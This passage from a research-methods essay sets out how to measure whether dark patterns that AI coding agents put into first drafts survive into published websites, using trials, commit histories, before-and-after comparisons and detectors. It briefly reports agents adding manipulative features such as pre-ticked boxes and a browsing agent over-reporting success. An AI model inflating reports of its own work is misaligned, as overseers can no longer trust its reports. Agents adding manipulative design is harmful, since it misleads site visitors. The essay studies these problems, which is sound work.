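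Here, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of published websites with deceptive design in the two groups. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test with a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

For first drafts, *Deception at Scale* reported these shares as 54.2% without the values and 38.9% with them. If published pages differed by as much, the numerator would be about 3.81 and the denominator about 0.0234, so each group would need 163 builders. But that assumes none of the improvement is lost before publication. The next table keeps the usual prompt's share at 54.2% and uses smaller gaps.

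| Pass-through | Share with the values prompt | Builders per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.9% | 163 |
| 0.5 | 46.6% | 667 |
| 0.3 | 49.6% | About 1,860 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of builders needed, because the formula squares the gap. If pass-through were 0.5, a trial with 163 builders per group would probably miss the effect, and readers might wrongly conclude that defaults don't matter.

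The numbers in the table include only people who publish. In Deng and colleagues' collection of open-source apps, 11.32% of the web apps were live. At that rate, about 5,900 people per group would have to start a website for 667 to publish one. Volunteers with a real project would presumably publish more often. Paying people to publish would also raise the rate, but it would bring in pages that their owners would otherwise have abandoned.

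Comparing only the people who publish could also mislead. The values prompt might produce plainer pages, and the owners who most want to sell aggressively might give up in disappointment. The remaining websites would then look more honest, even if the prompt had changed none of them. The researchers should therefore also report how many people in each group published anything.

Before recruiting human builders, it would be sensible to check whether the values list improves first drafts, since the 15-point gap could be due to chance. This check requires at least 163 drafts with each prompt.

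#### Why the raters mustn't know

The people who label the published websites shouldn't know which system prompt the agent had. Many labels depend on judgement, and a rater who expects the values to work may call a red button deceptive in one group and merely persuasive in the other. If the true gap is 7.7 points, a bias that changes the label on five of every 100 pages in one group could hide about two-thirds of it, or exaggerate it by as much.

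To keep raters blind to which group a website came from, somebody has to mix the two groups' websites together and remove code comments that repeat the system prompt. Unlike the raters for *Deception at Scale*, these raters shouldn't see the model's explanations of its designs, because a phrase such as "informed consent" would reveal the prompt. Mixing first drafts in with the published websites also helps keep raters from going easier on pages they know are live.

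A trial's main weakness is that participants may not behave like ordinary builders. People who know that researchers will inspect their websites may be more careful than usual, especially if the invitation mentions manipulation. An invitation to a study of "how people build websites" would be accurate without revealing the full purpose, which the researchers could explain afterwards.

### Following a ticked box through an app's history

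Researchers can also study websites that already exist. A project's commit history keeps its earlier versions, so it can show when a feature arrived and when it left. In this invented example, a minus sign marks the old line and a plus sign the new one:

```diff
- <input type="checkbox" name="newsletter" checked>
+ <input type="checkbox" name="newsletter">
```

Researchers estimate retention by listing the manipulative features in the first working version of each app, such as a pre-ticked newsletter box, and counting how many are still in the live version. For apps that started without a given feature, they count how many gained it later.

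The hard part is finding apps that an agent built, since nobody labels them. Deng and colleagues searched GitHub for traces that the agents leave behind. Projects that use Claude Code contain a folder called `.claude`, and Lovable names itself as the author in the page's code:

```html
<meta name="author" content="Lovable" />
```

The search found 74,800 projects. The researchers removed those that were very small, very large, barely documented or not really applications, which left 38,078. Finally, they looked for signatures such as "Generated with Claude Code" in the commits and kept the 9,041 projects in which AI had made the first commit and nearly all the later ones. This last step is necessary because, as *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) notes, a project can contain an agent's files even if the agent wrote none of its commits.

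The 984 live web apps in this collection would be enough for a first estimate. If one in ten had started with a ticked newsletter box and 85% of those boxes were still ticked, the margin of error on that 85% would be about seven percentage points. Rarer features would need a bigger collection.

#### Who leaves no trace

This method misses many non-experts. A yoga teacher can publish a website from an app-building service without a GitHub account, and outsiders can't search private projects. The search covered two agents, so it would find an app from Replit or Base44 only if its builder had also used one of those agents. Someone who copies code from a chat window may leave no trace.

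People can also turn off the traces that agents leave. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) describe a Claude Code setting that stops it from signing commits, and they looked for traces of more than 50 agents to miss fewer projects. The people whose projects still carry traces are probably more technical than the typical non-expert builder. They may also remove more of what the agent adds, so the measured retention would understate how much non-experts such as yoga teachers keep. Analysing Lovable's projects separately from Claude Code's would help, because Claude Code's users are more likely to be programmers.

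#### Counting features instead of lines

Several studies have followed agents' code through commit histories, but they count lines. *Will It Survive?* (2026) tracked 648,959 lines in 215 open-source projects. When every accepted contribution was weighted equally, a line from an agent was about 17% less likely to be changed at any given moment than a line from a person.

To measure whether a checkbox stays ticked by default, researchers would have to check each version of the code for the ticked box rather than count modified lines. If an agent restyles the form, the line with the checkbox counts as modified, even though the box may still be ticked.

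Researchers also have to decide what counts as a separate observation. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* varied nine such choices across 88 analyses of agents including Devin, which works with little supervision. When every line counted as independent, 15 of 22 analyses comparing code across projects found that people or agents changed Devin's code sooner than human code. Only three did so after allowing for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together. Similarly, if a website's owner decides to untick all six newsletter boxes, that is one decision, and counting it as six would make the result look more certain than it is.

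The main weakness of commit histories is that they rarely include the owner's requests. If a countdown clock appears in the fifth commit, the history doesn't show whether the owner asked for a clock or just for more sign-ups. A count of later additions therefore mixes those the owner requested with those the agent chose, which have opposite implications for how much the agent matters. The first commit may also come after several rounds of revision, in which case the original draft is lost.

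### Comparing websites before and after a change

Sometimes a service changes a default for everybody, which gives researchers an experiment they could never afford to run. They can compare websites built shortly before and shortly after the change. But the share of websites with a ticked box could have fallen anyway, for instance because of a well-publicised fine, so they also need websites from services that changed nothing. Here is an invented example:

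| Share of new websites with a ticked box | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service that changed its default | 40% | 28% | 12 points |
| Services that didn't | 38% | 34% | 4 points |

The four-point fall elsewhere is the best guess at what would have happened without the change, so the other eight points are attributed to the new default. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. If monthly audits found that the share of drafts with a ticked box fell by 16 points at the first service and stayed the same elsewhere, pass-through would be 0.5 (8 divided by 16).

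Lovable's author tag is part of the page, so a program could look for it on live websites as well as on GitHub. The program would miss sites whose owners had removed the tag, and it would need other identifying marks to find sites made with other services.

#### What could go wrong

The biggest risk to the measurement is a change in who uses the service. Suppose 60% of online shops have a ticked box, compared with 20% of other websites. If shops rise from 30% to 50% of a service's new websites, the overall share with a ticked box rises from 32% to 40%, even though no default has changed. That increase would cancel an eight-point improvement. The comparison group removes the problem only if the same shift happens there.

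Such shifts are likely because the user base is growing quickly. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimated that 15% to 19% of GitHub projects showed traces of coding agents in October 2025. By February 2026, Robbes and colleagues put the figure at 22% to 29%. Late adopters may well want different websites than early adopters do. Comparing shops with shops and studios with studios would reduce this bias, as would comparing only the last week before the change with the first week after it.

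The effect of a new model is harder to measure than that of a platform default that changes alone on a known date, as Supabase's did for new projects on 30 May 2026. A new model changes many parts of the agent's behaviour at once, so a fall in ticked newsletter boxes could come from better instructions, different layouts or forms that no longer include the box. Competing services may also adopt the same model within days, and they could then no longer serve as a comparison group.

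Other changes can coincide with the new default and make its effect hard to isolate, as noyb's complaints did with OneTrust's new "reject" button. The same problem would arise if a service rewrote its agent's instructions after a scandal, because its customers would have read about the scandal too.

Researchers should also examine every website at the same age, such as 30 days after it went live, because owners of websites from before the change have had longer to revise them, or to abandon them and take them offline. They should date each website by when its owner started it, since a website published in June may have been drafted in May.

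Comparing the two groups of websites over several months before the change provides a partial check. If they were already diverging, the estimated effect of the default will include that existing trend. But even if they had been changing in parallel, something other than the default could still separate them afterwards. This is the main weakness of the design, because nobody assigned builders to services at random.

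### Can anyone recognise a manipulative page reliably?

All four designs depend on somebody correctly labelling thousands of pages, and experts often disagree at first. In *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand, 2026), two annotators looked for dark patterns on the websites of data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. On the first 20 websites, their agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. After they discussed their disagreements, agreement rose to 0.74 on the next 20. The raters for *Deception at Scale* wrote a handbook early on but still disagreed a lot in the first two rounds of labelling, so they refined the definitions of some patterns.

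In *DeceptiLens* (2025), by Kocyigit, Rossi and colleagues, 14 researchers who had published on dark patterns judged screenshots, three researchers to each one. All three agreed in only 72% of cases, though they just had to say whether a particular pattern was present. A study of published websites would therefore need at least two raters per page, a written handbook and a practice round.

#### Automated detectors

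Software could label far more pages than people can. *AidUI* (2023), an early detector that reads screenshots, missed about a third of the dark patterns (recall 0.67), and about a third of its warnings were wrong (precision 0.66). Xue and Said (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study on Dark Patterns*, found that eight detection tools together could recognise only 31 of 68 types.

Language models are better at identifying dark patterns in clear cases. In a study by Kocyigit and colleagues, GPT-4o found every pattern that all three experts agreed on, with a precision of 86%. Its precision dropped to 61% where the experts were split. In *DECEPTICON* (2025), models correctly identified dark patterns on 32% to 71% of the steps in a task, depending on the model.

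Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5 a browser and had it find out how a person could request their own data from each broker, click through the process and report any dark patterns. On 100 websites that people had already labelled, its precision was 88% and its recall 74% when it was given worked examples. With definitions alone, both figures were about 60%. Some of the examples came from the same 100 websites, so the higher figures may be slightly inflated.

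The agent found every case of a distracting visual element, but only 40.5% of the cases where a website hid information. It also failed to complete the process on about a fifth of the other 356 websites, often because of browser crashes or tests meant to block bots. The agent's software reported success more often than it should have, so researchers can't rely on those reports to identify which websites the agent examined.

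An imperfect detector can still be useful. The published figures for the browsing agent imply that it raised a false alarm in about 6% of the cases where a pattern was absent. If a new default cut the true share of pages with a pattern from 50% to 40%, such a detector would flag about 40% before and 33% after, so a ten-point improvement would be measured as about seven. The estimate of pass-through would still be correct if the detector made errors at the same rates on drafts and on published pages, because the measured changes in both would shrink in the same proportion.

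A change in defaults that replaces one pattern with another could make the results misleading. If an agent stopped using glaring buttons and started hiding a site's terms, this detector would catch nearly all of the old pages but fewer than half of the new ones. The results would show an improvement even though visitors were worse off. Researchers should therefore measure the detector's error rates separately for each pattern and each group of websites.

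Lin's audit would use software to flag faint text, "accept" buttons much larger than their "decline" buttons, and phrases such as "offer expires". People would then review the flagged designs, which would remove false alarms but not find deceptive designs the software missed. Reviewers could estimate how many it missed by also checking a random sample of the designs it didn't flag. If the software passed 350 of the 600 designs, and reviewers checked 50 of those and found five with deceptive design, about 35 of the 350 would probably have it.

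#### What a screenshot can't show

A screenshot can't show that a countdown clock restarts when the page reloads, or that members can't delete their accounts. Several of the experts interviewed by Kocyigit and colleagues said a screenshot alone was often not enough, and one pointed out that the AI couldn't determine whether a claim was true.

A rater or browsing agent should therefore follow a fixed routine for each published website: reload the page, wait for any countdown to run out, decline every offer, sign up with a test address and then try to leave. Sun and colleagues recorded full sessions in a similar way but stopped before submitting any requests, to avoid burdening the companies. A study of small studios should be equally careful, since a fake booking could take a real customer's place in a class.

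Researchers can often spot an invented visitor count by reading the code, unless the number comes from the studio's server. They can't tell from the code whether a testimonial's author exists. In a trial, they can ask the owner. In the other designs, they will often have to record the claim as unverified.

### What only the platforms know

App-building services already hold most of the data that outsiders would struggle to collect. They have the owner's requests, every draft, the published version and the system prompt in force on each date. They also have records of private projects, abandoned projects and changes made before the first commit. By comparing the requests with the drafts, a service could tell whether the owner asked for a clock or the agent added it unprompted.

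A service could also run the randomised trial far more easily than a university. Lovable reports about 170,000 new projects a day. If 11.32% of projects were published, the trial would need roughly 11,800 to get two groups of 667 published websites, and Lovable's users would start that many in less than two hours. The service would then have to wait for owners to finish and publish their websites. Even if only one project in 100 was made by a non-expert and suitable for the study, recruitment would take about a week.

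Privacy is an obstacle, because people paste business plans and sometimes passwords into these chats. But researchers wouldn't need the chats. For each feature and model version, a service could publish how many first drafts contained the feature, how many of those drafts went live with it, how many owners requested it later and how many times the agent added it without a specific request. Researchers would also need to know how many drafts without the feature went live to calculate builder addition.

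Services may not want to publish figures that make their agents look manipulative, and they would define what gets counted. An outside auditor could check a random sample of projects under a confidentiality agreement, using a handbook written before anyone saw the results.
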